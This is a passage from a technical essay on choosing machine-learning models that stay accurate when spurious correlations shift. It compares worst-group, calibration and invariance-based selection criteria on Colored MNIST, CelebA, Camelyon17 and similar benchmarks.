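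Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, justify this measure because accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Apart from sampling error, worst-group validation accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy for every target that differs from the sources only in its mix of groups, including one where the correlation between colour and label reverses completely. The measure also exposes a model that gives every image the same label, which would score 50% with either set of weights above but scores zero in two of the groups.

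The guarantee can be too cautious. In a target where colour agreed with the label 90% of the time, the shape rule would be 15 points less accurate than the colour rule. The size of the smallest group also limits the score's precision. The two groups in which colour and label disagree have about 700 validation images each, so an accuracy of 75% in one of them has a standard error of 1.6 points.

### How much selection depends on group labels

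Experiments on real photographs show a large gap between models chosen by average accuracy and models chosen by worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in CelebA, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. They compared ERM with *group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation), which puts more weight during training on whichever groups currently have the highest loss. The table shows test accuracies in per cent.

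| Training method | Regularisation | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Standard | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Group DRO | Standard | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| ERM | Strong penalty on large weights | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Group DRO | Strong penalty on large weights | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| ERM | Early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 |
| Group DRO | Early stopping | 91.8 | 88.3 |

Choosing among these six models by average accuracy would pick one with 37.8% accuracy on its worst group. The model with the highest worst-group accuracy has the lowest average accuracy. Group DRO made no difference under standard regularisation because both networks had memorised nearly all the training images, which left almost no errors in any group to correct. Reweighting held-out images avoids this problem because the candidates have not trained on them.

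Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured the effect of selection directly. They ran seven training methods on CelebA, Waterbirds and two text datasets, with 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method and dataset. They then chose settings and stopping points by worst-group validation accuracy or, for comparison, by average validation accuracy. These are the resulting worst-group test accuracies for four of the methods, averaged over the datasets:

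| Training method | Group labels used in training | Selected by worst group | Selected by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Reweighting so that classes are balanced | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Discarding data until groups are equal in size | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Selecting by average accuracy lowered performance by between 10.4 and 24.4 points across all seven methods. Plain ERM with group labels in the validation set did better than group DRO without them, even though group DRO had group labels for the whole training set. If a company can afford to annotate only one of the two sets, the validation set is the better choice, and it is usually much smaller.

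### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that when the validation data has no group labels, selecting models by *worst-class accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any one class, seems to do nearly as well as selecting with group labels. They trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, and selecting this way lost on average less than two points of worst-group accuracy. On six of the datasets, they also stopped each training run where a given validation score peaked and compared the result with an oracle that stopped at the best worst-group accuracy.

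| Validation score | CelebA | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Overall accuracy | −18.6 | −1.9 | −30.9 | −15.0 |

Selecting by worst-class accuracy would not help on Colored MNIST. The colour rule is right on 85% of the images in each class and the shape rule on 75%, so the colour rule scores higher on worst-class accuracy, just as it does on overall accuracy.

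Selecting by worst-class accuracy works on other datasets largely because their classes are unbalanced. Idrissi and colleagues point out that class imbalance goes together with group imbalance in most common benchmarks. Only 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, for example, so a model that rarely predicts "blond" does badly on the whole class and on blond men in particular. Yang and colleagues classify only two of the six datasets, CelebA and MetaShift, as having a spurious correlation. Selecting by worst-class accuracy loses the most on CelebA, and on MetaShift, which has no marked class imbalance, it does only 0.4 points better than selecting by overall accuracy. The small average loss is therefore weak evidence that a developer can do without group labels when a feature reverses.

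### Too few counterexamples

With p = 0.1, one disagreeing image in Colored MNIST counts as much as 51 agreeing ones. This does little harm when there are 1,400 disagreeing images, but real validation sets can have far fewer.

Delzer and Bender (2026) tested this situation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of their datasets had 200 validation images, and in the more extreme versions the misleading feature agreed with the label 98% of the time. This left two validation images in each of the two groups where it disagreed. When they selected models by ordinary validation accuracy, a network trained on tissue images from two of the Camelyon17 hospitals scored 99.0% in validation but 9.2% on its worst test group.

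Group-based selection relies on very few images here. Weights with p = 0.5 reduce the 200 images to an effective sample size of 16. In a group of two images, a candidate's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A candidate with a true accuracy of 40% on such a group still has a 16% chance of classifying both images correctly, while one with a true accuracy of 80% has a 36% chance of misclassifying at least one. In a search over hundreds of settings, some bad candidates will get perfect scores by luck.

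Delzer and Bender selected models by the mean of the four group accuracies, but the validation scores were often misleading. One of their methods removes the misleading feature from a chosen layer of the network. On a version of CelebA, the first layer scored best in validation, but the sixth was best on the test data. On a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, the selected model reached 76.6% on the test data, and changing one setting would have given 81.1%. On simple synthetic images, validation scores were too high but still ranked the models roughly correctly. Methods with few settings to tune gave steadier results, probably because trying fewer combinations leaves fewer chances for a lucky score.

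Published results on Waterbirds avoid this difficulty. Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset, so they could split each type of bird in the validation set equally between land and water backgrounds. If the validation set had the same mix as the training set, the smallest group would have about 14 of its 1,199 images, and an accuracy of 80% in that group would have a standard error of about 11 points. Sagawa and colleagues expected tuning on such a set to be "more challenging and noisy".

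The company could follow their example and deliberately look for counterexamples instead of drawing its validation scans at random. It would need about 170 images from a group to separate a candidate with 75% accuracy in that group from one with 65% by two standard errors, or fewer if the two candidates tend to fail on the same images. If the group makes up 1% of the scans, a random sample would need about 17,000 scans to include 170 from the group.

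### No counterexamples at all

If the feature always agrees with the label, two of the four groups are empty and the weight for disagreeing images is 0.5/0, which is undefined. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) created this situation with breast MRI scans. In its training and validation data, every image with a tumour came from a scanner with one magnetic field strength, and every image without a tumour came from a scanner with another. The test set came from randomly chosen patients.

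| Feature tied to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52–55% |
| Vertical orientation of the image | 100% | 52% |
| Patient's ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| None | 71–79% | 77–82% |

The ranges cover two network architectures and, in the last row, three training set sizes. Ethnicity did much less damage than field strength, although it was just as strongly correlated with the label, presumably because it is harder to detect in a scan. A developer who knew that models usually reach about 75% accuracy on this task would have found 99% suspicious. Without that knowledge, the validation accuracy would not have revealed the problem, and images from the two kinds of scanner look the same to the eye.

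Sometimes the developer can make the missing examples. Turning images upside down can test whether a classifier relies on orientation, but simulating a different magnet is much harder. Delzer and Bender tried a more general approach called counterfactual knowledge distillation. A generative model alters each image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher then decides whether the true class has changed too. If only the background has changed, the altered image keeps its old label and becomes a counterexample.

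The share of altered images on which the teacher agrees with the classifier is also a score for selecting models without group labels. Models trained and selected this way had the highest average group accuracy on six of nine dataset versions. On one version of Camelyon17 they were no better than the uncorrected network, and Delzer and Bender could not tell why. Their teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, so the company would need an expert who could judge artificial scans as well as that network did.

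### Features that nobody thought to annotate

Group labels protect only against the features they describe. Suppose each Colored MNIST image also had a border that matched the label 80% of the time, independently of colour. A candidate that relied on the border would score 80% in every group defined by label and colour, and beat the shape rule under all the measures above. If the border's correlation with the label reversed in the target, validation would again have picked the wrong model.

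Misleading features can arise by accident. Delzer and Bender set out to study staining in Camelyon17 and gender in CelebA. In their Camelyon17 sample, a black bar covered part of some images from one hospital, and by chance all of those images belonged to the same class. In their CelebA sample, background colour seems to have become associated with hair colour.

An approximate label for the misleading feature can still be useful. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment without gender labels. They instead gave group DRO labels for wearing lipstick and for four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with gender labels and 37.8% for ERM. However, lipstick is a good stand-in for gender in these photographs. The experiment also kept the type of strong penalty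 that had worked in the main experiment, so it is better evidence that training tolerates inexact groups than that model selection does.

### Inferring the groups

Several methods try to find the groups automatically. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the mistakes of a first model:

1. Train a model with ERM for a small number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
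3. Train a second model on data in which those examples appear many times over.

If the first model has learned the misleading feature, most of the examples it misclassifies are the counterexamples. On four datasets, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM and closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, without using group labels in training.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tuned the settings of Just Train Twice, including the length of the first training run and the number of repetitions, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, and they describe those labels as essential. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned both Just Train Twice and ERM by worst-group accuracy over 50 settings, Just Train Twice's lead shrank to 0.6 points. When they selected by average accuracy, Just Train Twice reached 54.4% and ERM 57.9%. *Improved Group Robustness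 via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) notes that methods of this kind need careful tuning on group-labelled validation data before they infer the groups accurately.

A developer might instead use the first model's mistakes only for validation, scoring every candidate on the validation images that the first model gets wrong. This would work very well on Colored MNIST with "-90%" as the target, because a first model that follows colour gets exactly the counterexamples wrong, and the shape rule scores 75% on them.

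With "+90%" as the target, however, ERM learns shape and misclassifies the images with flipped labels. The shape rule scores 0% on those images and the colour rule scores 45%, so the same procedure would reject a good candidate. The developer needs to make opposite decisions in the two cases, but cannot tell them apart without knowing what the first model has learned.

*Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) describes another method, GEORGE, which clusters the network's internal features and treats the clusters as groups. The paper also says that relatively little work deals with the case where neither the training nor the validation data has group labels.

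Delzer and Bender used Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. They obtained usable groups for only five of their nine dataset versions, mostly by inspecting plots and drawing the clusters by hand. In a version of CelebA where a watermark misleads the classifier about whether people are smiling, the method assigned 30 images to a group whose true size was ten, and only six of those 30 belonged there.

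These errors affected selection even when training had succeeded. On the smiling task, Delzer and Bender applied a correction that penalises the network's sensitivity to the watermark. The model selected with true group labels had an average group accuracy of 68.7% on the test data, compared with 57.0% for the model selected with inferred labels. With inferred labels, the model ranked twelfth in validation would have done about as well as the best one found with true labels.

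## Selecting by stability across source domains when the feature is unknown

Group-based selection needs a label for the misleading feature, but a company that doesn't know what might mislead its classifier still knows which hospital each scan came from. If a candidate's predictions are more reliable in one source hospital than in the other, the candidate may depend on something whose meaning differs between hospitals and could differ again in the third. Several published selection rules therefore prefer candidates that behave the same way in every source domain.

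### Why every source-only rule needs an assumption

No rule that uses only source data can choose the right model for every target. Liu and colleagues prove this with two single-image targets that have the same source data but different best candidates, so any such rule must sometimes choose wrongly for at least one of them.

After training on the "+90%" and "+80%" domains of Colored MNIST, a developer might face a new domain where colour again agrees with the label 90% of the time, or one where it agrees 10% of the time. The shape rule is 15 points less accurate than the colour rule in the first case and 65 points more accurate in the second. If these are the only possibilities, the shape rule is better on average whenever the chance of a reversal is above 15/80, or about 19%. The source data are the same either way, so the developer has to get that probability from elsewhere.

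Liu and colleagues also give a condition under which a source ranking carries over to the target. They write each candidate's target accuracy as the sum of an increasing function of its source accuracy and a residual. Two candidates keep their order if the function's values for them differ by more than the largest difference between any two residuals. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule is ahead on the sources and 65 points behind on the target, so the residuals differ by more than 65 points whichever increasing function is used. A developer without target data cannot check the condition, because the residuals depend on target accuracy.

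Stability rules assume that a feature's relation to the label may change more in the target domain if it varies across the source domains, and will stay the same if it is constant across them.

### Stability on Colored MNIST

A candidate that follows colour in a share s of disagreements has an accuracy of 0.75 + 0.15s in "+90%" and 0.75 + 0.05s in "+80%". The accuracy gap between the two domains is therefore 0.10s, which increases with the candidate's reliance on colour. A developer can measure this gap without having considered colour as a feature.

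| Candidate | "+90%" | "+80%" | Gap | "-90%" (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 10% |
| Follows colour in half of disagreements | 82.5% | 77.5% | 5 points | 42.5% |
| Shape rule | 75% | 75% | 0 | 75% |
| Same guess for every image | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

With about 4,650 validation images per source domain, the shape rule's gap has a standard error of 0.9 points, so a 10-point gap is easy to tell from zero.

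The last row is a problem for selecting by stability alone. A network that has learned nothing is as stable as the shape rule, so the choice between them would depend on sampling error. Selection therefore has to use accuracy as well as stability.

Real domains also differ in difficulty. If the second hospital's scans are blurrier, a classifier that relies only on the tumour will be less accurate there, and the gap will look like evidence that it relies on a spurious feature. Most published criteria use more specific measures of stability than the accuracy gap.

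### Where to put the accuracy floor

One way to exclude useless candidates is to keep only those whose source accuracy is close to the best, then choose the most stable of them. The accuracy floor limits how well the chosen model can do on the target. If the pool contains the colour rule, the best source accuracy is 85%. A tolerance of 0.5 points keeps candidates with at least 84.5%, which requires 0.75 + 0.10s ≥ 0.845, or s ≥ 0.95. Target accuracy is then at most 0.75 − 0.65 × 0.95, or about 13%.

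| Tolerance below the best source accuracy | Smallest s that passes | Highest possible target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.95 | 13% |
| 1 point | 0.90 | 16.5% |
| 5 points | 0.50 | 42.5% |
| 7.5 points | 0.25 | 59% |
| 10 points | 0 | 75% |

A tolerance of half a point excludes every candidate worth choosing. To keep the shape rule as a candidate, the developer would have to accept a loss of ten points on the source domains.

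A very low floor also causes problems. With a floor of 60%, a half-trained network that reads digits badly could be as stable as one that reads them well, and the selection rule might pick either. The ideal floor on Colored MNIST is just below 75%, because a quarter of the labels are wrong and no classifier based on shape can exceed 75%. This number can't be worked out from source accuracies alone. A company that had measured the error rate of its diagnoses would know the highest accuracy possible for a classifier that ignores those errors, but it would still have to guess how close a good classifier can get.

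### Variation of features within each class

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, measure stability inside the network. For a single feature φ, such as the output of one unit, they define

variation(φ) = largest distance between P(φ | label, domain e) and P(φ | label, domain e′)

over all labels and all pairs of source domains. The distance can be total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Images with label 1 are red 90% of the time in one source domain and 80% in the other, so colour has a variation of 0.10. Shape has a variation of zero.

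They also define a feature's informativeness. For each pair of labels, they take the distance between the feature's distributions under the two labels in the domain where that distance is smallest, then average over all pairs. Informativeness is 0.6 for colour, 0.5 for shape and zero for a constant. Requiring some informativeness serves the same purpose as the accuracy floor.

An *expansion function* then limits how much an informative feature's variation can grow from the source domains to all domains. Ye and colleagues prove that on Colored MNIST, the growth factor is the largest difference in colour-flip rate between any two domains, divided by the largest difference between any two source domains. With flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in the sources and 0.9 in the target, the factor is 0.8/0.1 = 8. A variation of 0.10 across the sources can therefore become 0.80 across all domains, as it does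 for colour.

To select a model, they compute

score = source validation accuracy − r₀ × V

where V is the average variation of the 2,048 features that feed the network's last layer. The weight r₀ should reflect the expansion function, which is unknown without the target. They estimate it instead as the standard deviation of accuracy divided by the standard deviation of V, using the candidates within ten points of the best source accuracy.

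In the two-feature formula, measuring variation on the predictions gives V = 0.10s and a score of 0.75 + 0.10s(1 − r₀). Any weight r₀ above 1 favours the shape rule, and a weight of 7.5 makes the score equal to target accuracy. But the estimated weight is 1, because accuracy and variation both rise by 0.10 as s goes from zero to one, so all the candidates tie. The same happens whenever accuracy rises linearly with variation. Real networks would not tie exactly, especially with variation measured on internal features, but this way of setting the weight does not ensure that it is large enough.

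On Colored MNIST, Ye and colleagues plot target accuracy against each component of the score. Target accuracy falls as either validation accuracy or variation rises, so low variation is a useful sign of higher target accuracy on this dataset. They do not report the target accuracy of the model that the combined score would select there.

They do report it for three datasets of photographs and drawings, with 200 models for each choice of target domain.

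| Dataset | Source validation | Accuracy minus variation |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.9% | 86.6% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| VLCS | 75.7% | 76.3% |

The score selected a better model for nine of the twelve targets, the same model for two, and a slightly worse one for the last. The domains in these datasets differ mainly in how objects look, so the results do not show whether the score helps when a feature's correlation with the label reverses.

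Ye and colleagues also used OfficeHome to test the assumption behind the score, measuring about two million features from thousands of trained networks. Some features that barely varied across the source domains varied a great deal in the target, but these were uninformative. Among features with an informativeness of at least 0.15, those with low variation across the sources also had limited variation overall.

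### Calibration in every source domain

A classifier is *calibrated* in a domain if its probabilities match the observed frequencies there. For example, 90% of the scans to which it gives a 90% chance of disease should show disease. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose calibration in every source domain as the measure of stability. In their example, a classifier gives a group of patients a 90% chance of being ill, but the true rate is 85% in one hospital and 95% in the other. The features behind that prediction are evidently related to illness differently in the two hospitals. A candidate can be less accurate in a harder domain and still count as stable, provided its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

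On the pooled Colored MNIST sources, a red image has label 1 with probability 0.85, so a classifier that uses only colour should predict 0.85 for red images. The true rate is 0.90 in "+90%" and 0.80 in "+80%", which leaves a calibration error of 0.05 in each domain. No other prediction lowers the average error, which is 0.05 for any value between 0.80 and 0.90. A classifier that uses only shape predicts 0.75, which matches the true rate in both domains.

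A network may also use shape to adjust its confidence while still following colour whenever the two disagree. Its predictions are the same as the colour rule's, but its average calibration error is slightly lower, at about 0.043. Calibration still exposes it. A constant prediction of 0.5 has no calibration error at all, as Wald and colleagues recognise, so they add an accuracy floor:

1. Choose a minimum source accuracy.
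2. Recalibrate each candidate with isotonic regression, which replaces its scores with probabilities through a function that never decreases.
3. Measure the expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, in each source domain separately.
4. Among the candidates above the minimum, choose the one with the lowest average error.

They call the second step crucial because a simple adjustment can make a badly calibrated network well calibrated. Without this step, the rule would reject such a network for a fault that is easy to fix.

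The rule was tested on the standard Colored MNIST sources with a pool of 300 networks, of which 100 were trained with ERM, 100 with IRM, and 100 with a penalty on calibration error in each domain.

| Selection rule | Accuracy on "-90%" |
|---|---|
| Highest source accuracy | 11.0% |
| Lowest calibration error, floor below 75% | 65.0% |
| Lowest calibration error, floor above 75% | falls sharply towards the result of the first rule |

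This is the best evidence that a selection method using only source data can avoid models that rely on colour. It chose a model 54 points better than the one source validation chose from the same pool. The result also confirms that the floor matters, since accuracy dropped once the floor excluded models based on shape. Wald and colleagues could recognise 75% as the turning point because they knew how the dataset was made.

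The pool of networks also matters, because two thirds of them were trained with methods designed to ignore colour. A pool of twenty ordinary ERM models might have contained none close to 65%.

Across the whole pool, calibration error correlated at −0.92 with target accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRM penalty measured on the same validation data. When used to select models on the standard domains, the two gave similar results except at high floors. Calibration did better on a version with only 5% label noise, but there shape is right 95% of the time and colour averages 85% on the sources, so by the two-feature formula source validation would also have selected shape.

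On Camelyon17, networks with lower calibration error in the four source hospitals tended to have higher accuracy in the fifth. Wald and colleagues had adjusted or partly retrained some of these networks to improve their calibration, so the result is weaker evidence for using calibration error to choose among networks without those changes.

### Training penalties as selection scores

Methods such as IRM and V-REx already compute a penalty during training that measures instability across source domains. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reuses these penalties for model selection, in a criterion called PAIR-s. The paper argues that choosing a model by accuracy alone discards the assumption that motivated the training method.

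Each candidate has several losses: its ordinary prediction loss L₁ and one or more invariance penalties L₂, L₃ and so on. The developer gives each a preference weight p, and PAIR-s favours candidates for which the weighted losses are as nearly equal as possible:

p₁L₁ = p₂L₂ = p₃L₃ = …

The ideal weight for each loss is one divided by the desired model's value for that loss. Penalties are usually tiny, so their weights are very large. In training, Chen and colleagues typically used relative weights of 1 for prediction loss, 10¹⁰ for the IRM penalty and 10¹² for the V-REx penalty.

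The accuracy-floor problem also applies to these weights, because the developer would need to know the desired model's loss to set them ideally. With logarithmic loss on Colored MNIST, the desired model, a calibrated shape classifier, has a loss of about 0.56 in both source domains. A colour classifier that assigns probability 0.85 to its predicted label has a loss of 0.34 in "+90%" and 0.51 in "+80%", with an average of 0.42 and a variance of 0.0075. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the weights from losses recorded during training, and prove that approximate weights can be enough when the penalties themselves identify the right model.

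The practical form of the IRM penalty is zero for some classifiers that use the spurious feature. Chen and colleagues give an example with two source domains. The invariant feature disagrees with the label 10% of the time in both, while the spurious feature disagrees with it 11% of the time in one and 40% in the other. One of the zero-penalty classifiers that use the spurious feature has a lower prediction loss than the invariant classifier, so a score based on that penalty would rank it higher. Chen and colleagues add the V-REx penalty to exclude it.

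They tested PAIR-s in DomainBed with several training methods, including DANN and Fishr. DANN trains features from which a second network cannot identify the domain, and Fishr matches the variance of gradients across domains. The table's averages cover all three Colored MNIST targets.

| Training method | "-90%", source validation | "-90%", PAIR-s | Average, source validation | Average, PAIR-s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
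| DANN | 10.0% | 10.9% | 51.5% | 51.9% |
| Group DRO | 9.9% | 13.0% | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| IRM | 9.9% | 24.2% | 51.6% | 52.1% |
| Fishr | 9.9% | 22.6% | 51.7% | 54.2% |

PAIR-s helped IRM and Fishr most, but their accuracy on the reversed domain was still well below chance. IRM also lost 4.9 points on "+90%" and 7.8 on "+80%", which cancelled most of its gain. On the wildlife photographs in Terra Incognita, PAIR-s raised IRM's accuracy in its worst target domain by 1.4 points but lowered its average over four domains by 3.8. For PACS, Chen and colleagues used labelled target data for validation, so their results do not show what a developer without such data could achieve.

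Liu and colleagues later compared two PAIR-style selectors on checkpoints from V-REx runs, using a set-up different from the original. The version that filtered candidates by validation accuracy gave almost the same target accuracy as source validation on all three datasets. The other version lost 7.4 points on OfficeHome, 9.7 on PACS and 1.8 on Terra Incognita. The filter therefore protected against bad choices, but it also left the selector little room to improve on source validation.

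Liu and colleagues also describe a 2023 method by Lyu and others that filters candidates by validation loss, then combines classification risk with the discrepancy between the network's features in different domains. On Colored MNIST, such a method's success would depend on whether it compares features within each class. Half the images in every domain are red, so a candidate that uses only colour has the same overall feature distribution in "+90%" and "+80%" and a discrepancy of zero. The distributions differ only among images with the same label, and Ye and colleagues measure the difference there.

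### Reliability among nearly equal checkpoints

The rule that Liu and colleagues themselves propose is more conservative. It chooses among checkpoints from a single training run:

1. Keep every checkpoint whose source accuracy is within 0.5 points of the best.
2. For each one, calculate the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model gives high probability to correct labels, and the calibration error for each class. Average both over the source domains.
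3. Rescale each measure so that the best remaining checkpoint scores 0 and the worst scores 1.
4. Choose the checkpoint whose larger score is smallest.

The rule was tested on 540 training runs across five training methods and three datasets. The 180 PACS runs were used to develop the rule, so the 360 runs on OfficeHome and Terra Incognita are the fairer test. On those, target accuracy rose by 0.21 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50. The improvement in the model's probabilities was a little clearer, since the intervals for both log-likelihood and calibration error exclude zero.

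Despite these averages, the rule lowered target accuracy in 118 of the 540 runs, and by at least one point in 76 of those. In a separate experiment on OfficeHome, averaging the weights of several checkpoints raised accuracy by 1.8 points over source validation, while the rule raised it by 0.1.

Liu and colleagues did not test Colored MNIST. By the earlier calculation, their tolerance of 0.5 points would limit the selection rule to about 13% accuracy on the reversed domain if the pool contained the colour rule. They wanted better probabilities without losing much accuracy, so a narrow tolerance made sense. Among the checkpoints that passed the floor, they found almost no relation between source and target accuracy, with average rank correlations between −0.05 and 0.14. A developer therefore loses little by choosing among them with another criterion.

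When they selected OfficeHome checkpoints by calibration error alone, without a floor, they picked the step-zero network, which had no training on the task, in about 95% of runs. Target accuracy was around 2%, compared with 61% for source validation. This is the same failure as the constant guess on Colored MNIST, but in a real training run. Selecting by log-likelihood alone, which also rewards correct predictions, avoided the collapse. It would not help against a reversal, because a colour classifier has a better log-likelihood than a shape classifier on the Colored MNIST sources.

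The best tolerance depended on the dataset. Among tolerances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 point, 0.1 gave the highest target accuracy on PACS and 1 gave the highest on Terra Incognita.

### Features that mislead equally in every source

All of these criteria depend on differences between the source domains. Suppose colour agreed with the label on 85% of images in both sources and on 10% in the target. A candidate's accuracy gap is s times the difference between the sources' agreement rates, so every candidate would have a gap of zero. The colour rule would have 85% accuracy, no calibration error and the same loss in both sources. It would beat the shape rule on accuracy and match it on every measure of stability, so a stability rule would choose it.

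Ye and colleagues give an even simpler case. In every source domain, images with label 0 have a red background and images with label 1 have a blue one, and in the other domains the colours are swapped. The source domains don't show whether the task is to recognise the digit or the background, and no expansion function can limit how much the background's variation grows.

A near match between the sources causes almost as much trouble. If colour agreed with the label on 85% of images in one source and 84% in the other, the colour rule's gap would be one point, with a standard error of about 0.7 on validation sets of the size used here. V-REx is especially sensitive to this because its penalty is a variance, so halving the difference between the agreement rates cuts the penalty to a quarter. When Chen and colleagues trained networks on increasingly similar pairs of source domains, V-REx's performance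 dropped more sharply than IRM's.

Two hospitals could easily share a misleading feature. If two hospitals in the same group follow the same procedure for sending suspected cancer patients to a particular scanner, the scanner will predict the diagnosis equally well in both. The pattern would not hold at a third hospital with a different procedure, and comparing the first two hospitals would not reveal this.

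Stability rules can also reject a good classifier. A real sign of disease may be clearer on one hospital's scanner than on the other's, so a good classifier that relies on that sign may behave differently on the two. A rule that gives stability too much weight would then select a more stable but less accurate classifier.

### How many source domains, and how different

Wald and colleagues prove that calibration can rule out spurious features if there are enough source domains. Their theorem concerns linear classifiers, normally distributed features and unlimited data in each domain. With d spurious features, a classifier that is calibrated in more than 2d domains must give all of those features zero weight, provided the domains are in *general position*, which excludes sets of domains that are too alike. The guarantee therefore needs three source domains for one spurious feature and 201 for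 a hundred. Wald and colleagues treat the theorem as motivation for using calibration with neural networks, rather than a full justification.

Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, argue that a shortage of source domains explains why domain generalisation methods rarely beat ERM. They assume that nature draws the domains at random from a population, and they compare a learner's error over the whole population with that of the best possible classifier. For the hardest populations, even a learner with unlimited data from each of E domains has an expected excess error of at least

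c × min( (m − 1)/(Eh), √((m − 1)/E) )

where c is a constant, m is the number of distinct inputs in their construction, and h measures how consistently the domains agree about labels. When they agree only weakly, the square root applies, and halving the error requires four times as many domains. The reason is similar to that for estimating a coin's bias. Each domain is like one toss, and collecting more images from a domain is like looking at the same toss more closely.

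The bound describes the worst case and applies only when there are at least as many domains as the model class's VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that is very large for neural networks. Colored MNIST has two source domains, far too few for the bound to apply. Wang and colleagues also state that no method beats random guessing on "-90%" under any of DomainBed's three selection procedures, but IRM reached 58.5% there with oracle selection.

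In their experiment on Colored MNIST, they varied the number of source domains from 2 to 192. They drew each domain's colour-flip rate at random between 0 and 1, and tested on a domain where colour agrees with the label half the time. The table shows some of the results with source validation.

| Source domains | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| 6 | 71.4% | 59.1% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% |
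| 48 | 73.9% | 72.2% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% |

Accuracy approaches the 75% limit for shape, but the experiment does not separate the number of domains from their diversity. Because the flip rates are random, colour points to the wrong label in many domains and tends to lose its value in the pooled data. By the two-feature formula, colour or its opposite beats shape on the sources only if colour's average agreement rate is above 0.75 or below 0.25. This happens one time in twelve with four random domains, and about one time in 200 with ten. Otherwise, ordinary source validation works, and it gives nearly the same results for ERM as oracle selection. The colour rule would score 50% on the target, so the target contains no reversal. Each added domain also brought 7,000 more training images, although these were probably the same digits in different colours.

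A hundred more source domains in which colour agrees with the label 85% of the time would not have helped. In the earlier Colored MNIST example, adding one source domain made little difference when colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in it, but closed most of the gap when colour agreed only 20% of the time. For the company, one more hospital with different scanners, patients and referral procedures would probably help more than several that resemble the first two. The company could also divide its existing scans by machine or by year and treat each part as a domain. This takes little work and may expose a feature whose relation to the diagnosis varies within a hospital but averages out to the same rate in both hospitals.

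## Training so that no candidate relies on the misleading feature

A stability rule has to pick out the good candidate from a pool that may also contain bad ones. A developer can instead try to keep the bad ones out. On Colored MNIST, source validation does no harm if no candidate uses colour. Suppose every candidate ignores colour and puts a share r of the digits in the correct half (0 to 4 or 5 to 9). It is right on 75% of those images and on 25% of the others, so its accuracy is

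0.75r + 0.25(1 − r) = 0.25 + 0.5r

in every domain. The most accurate candidate on the sources is then also the most accurate on the target.

This only works if no candidate relies mainly on colour. A single colour-based candidate would score 85% on the sources and be selected over all the others. A slight reliance on colour matters less. If all candidates read digits perfectly and none follows colour in more than a tenth of the cases where colour and digit disagree, the selected one still scores at least 68.5% on the target.

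### Removing the feature from the images

The simplest way to ensure that no candidate relies on colour is to remove it from the images. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a greyscale network that scored 73.5% on the source domains and 73.0% on the reversed domain. A developer could train twenty such networks with different learning rates and safely choose among them by source validation.

Arjovsky and colleagues call this network an oracle, because whoever builds it must already know that colour is the problem. Many features are harder to delete than colour. The company could crop out a hospital's name printed in the corner of a scan, but a scanner's characteristic noise affects every pixel. Deleting a feature also discards any useful information it carries. In stained tissue, for example, colour varies between laboratories but also helps distinguish structures.

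### The IRMv1 objective

IRM is meant to discard such features without the developer having to name them. In its ideal form, the network computes features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every source domain. That is hard to optimise, because checking one set of features means solving a separate training problem in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, IRMv1, which trains a network Φ to minimise

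Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ( d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1 )² ]

The sum runs over the source domains e. Rᵉ(Φ) is the network's average loss in domain e, so minimizing the first term alone is ordinary training. In the second term, w is a number that multiplies the network's output. The derivative measures whether the loss in domain e would fall if every output were scaled up or down a little. It is zero when the outputs already have the best scale for that domain. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the loss.

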